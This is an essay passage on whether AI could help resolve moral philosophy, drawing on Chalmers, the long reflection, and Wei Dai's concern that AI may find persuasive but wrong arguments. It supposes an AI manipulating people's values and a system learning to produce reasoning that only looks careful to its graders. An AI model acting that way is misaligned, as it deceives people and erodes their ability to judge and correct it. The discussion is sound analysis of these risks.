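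A lack of objective truths might explain the disagreement in ethics, but Chalmers notes that it would not explain why philosophers also disagree about whether such truths exist.

Philosophers' limited convergence is weak evidence that their arguments are bad. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen counts an argument as successful if it would convince ideal reasoners who began undecided, even if an ideal opponent argued back. This test resembles an idealized AI debate. Chalmers points out that real philosophers are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show that no argument passes this test. Their freedom to reject premises also protects them from arguments that are persuasive but mistaken.

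Chalmers suggests that artificial minds more intelligent than ours might eventually answer the big questions. If AI-written arguments led most philosophers to accept consequentialism within a year, the agreement alone would not show whether the AI had found better reasons or had learned what philosophers find hard to resist.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose leaving such questions open during a *long reflection*, a period in which people would first make civilization safe from catastrophe and then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. MacAskill has suggested a period of tens of thousands of years or more. Ord thinks centuries might be enough, and would allow a major step once people were confident about its general direction. MacAskill would have AI systems contribute arguments and new moral experiences,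 but would leave the judgements to people, at least at first.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, sees a danger in using AI to help answer moral and philosophical questions. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai's 2019 post, argues that a good long-term future depends on correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. Dai also compares human values to an image classifier, which can work well on ordinary photographs but fail badly on images designed to fool it. Similarly, our moral judgements may make sense only in familiar situations. An AI that sincerely tried to find arguments we would endorse might in effect search for the places where our judgement fails, and return arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong.

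Deliberate manipulation would be even harder to stop. A manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a good way to measure that. People who are certain of simple values can protect them by refusing to listen, but people who still hope to learn can't do this because they need to hear other views.

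In an online discussion of this argument, one AI safety researcher replied that people can reason explicitly, so they might notice when an intuition is wrong. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition check each other, but pointed out that they can both be wrong in the same way, as happens in cults. Another commenter trusted gut feelings more than reflection because gut feelings can stop someone from committing mass killing in the name of a grand theory. However, gut feelings protect people only from conclusions that feel wrong.

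A persuasive error becomes permanent if people act on it irreversibly, or if it leaves nobody who wants to reconsider. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* says that metaethics is unsolved, so uncertainty seems to be the right attitude for now. An AI that persuaded everyone of one theory of value today would leave them more confident than the known arguments justify. One person who replied to *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* is more hopeful, and expects that enough of the people overseeing AI will care about getting these questions right. But people who care about these questions can still be persuaded of wrong answers.

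### Would anyone notice the mistake?

Slowing down helps if mistakes become visible with time. Factual mistakes often do, when a prediction fails or a document turns up. A mistaken view about value may never produce a failed prediction, and extra time also lets people come up with more arguments. A civilization that debated for 10,000 years and then adopted the most convincing argument anyone had found would be doing best-of-N selection with an enormous N. That would help only if the most convincing arguments were also the most likely to be right. The pause in the experiment with philosophers did not reduce bias, but a typical answer took under two minutes, so the result is little evidence about centuries of reflection. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* questions whether humanity could reach such a period, sustain it or find the best future through it.

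Keeping several independent groups could expose errors that one group would miss. Prospect describes the kind of society MacAskill favours, which values moral exploration and lets rival opinions compete. Suppose that a sound argument convinces a group 60% of the time and an unsound one 20%. If one group is convinced, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of the argument being sound. If five groups judged independently and were all convinced, the ratio would be 243. If all five relied on the same AI adviser and always agreed, the ratio would still be 3.

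When groups disagree, a realist can infer that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. A relativist need not conclude that any of them is wrong. The groups might not need to agree if they could live together under fair institutions. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 interview with Dai, discusses this possibility.

Keeping decisions reversible limits the damage from a mistake only if someone later wants to reverse it. According to Stein's *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, MacAskill favors keeping options open because future generations will probably have greater insight than we do. That is less likely if persuasive AI has shaped their standards as well as their conclusions. They might then see no reason to change course, even if a constitution let them. Keeping some reviewers away from the original arguments would help, because their judgement would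 not depend on the same persuasion.

Developers could also reward AI for good reasoning instead of agreement. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their arguments, whatever the conclusion. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This assumes that graders can recognize better philosophy than they can produce, as people often can. But grades still depend on the grader's judgment, so a system could learn to write what only looks like careful reasoning to the grader, and each generation could pass its blind spots on to the next.

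Grading can also suppress true conclusions. A podcast from Forethought, a research group, discusses the risk that selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird would lock in mediocre values. In a society that took slavery for granted, graders might have marked down an argument for abolition as poor reasoning.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that relies less on graders. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then ask those systems about ethics. The plan assumes that the same habits of reasoning also work in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that they might not, because ethics may require the right starting intuitions, and a system could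 forecast perfectly without them.
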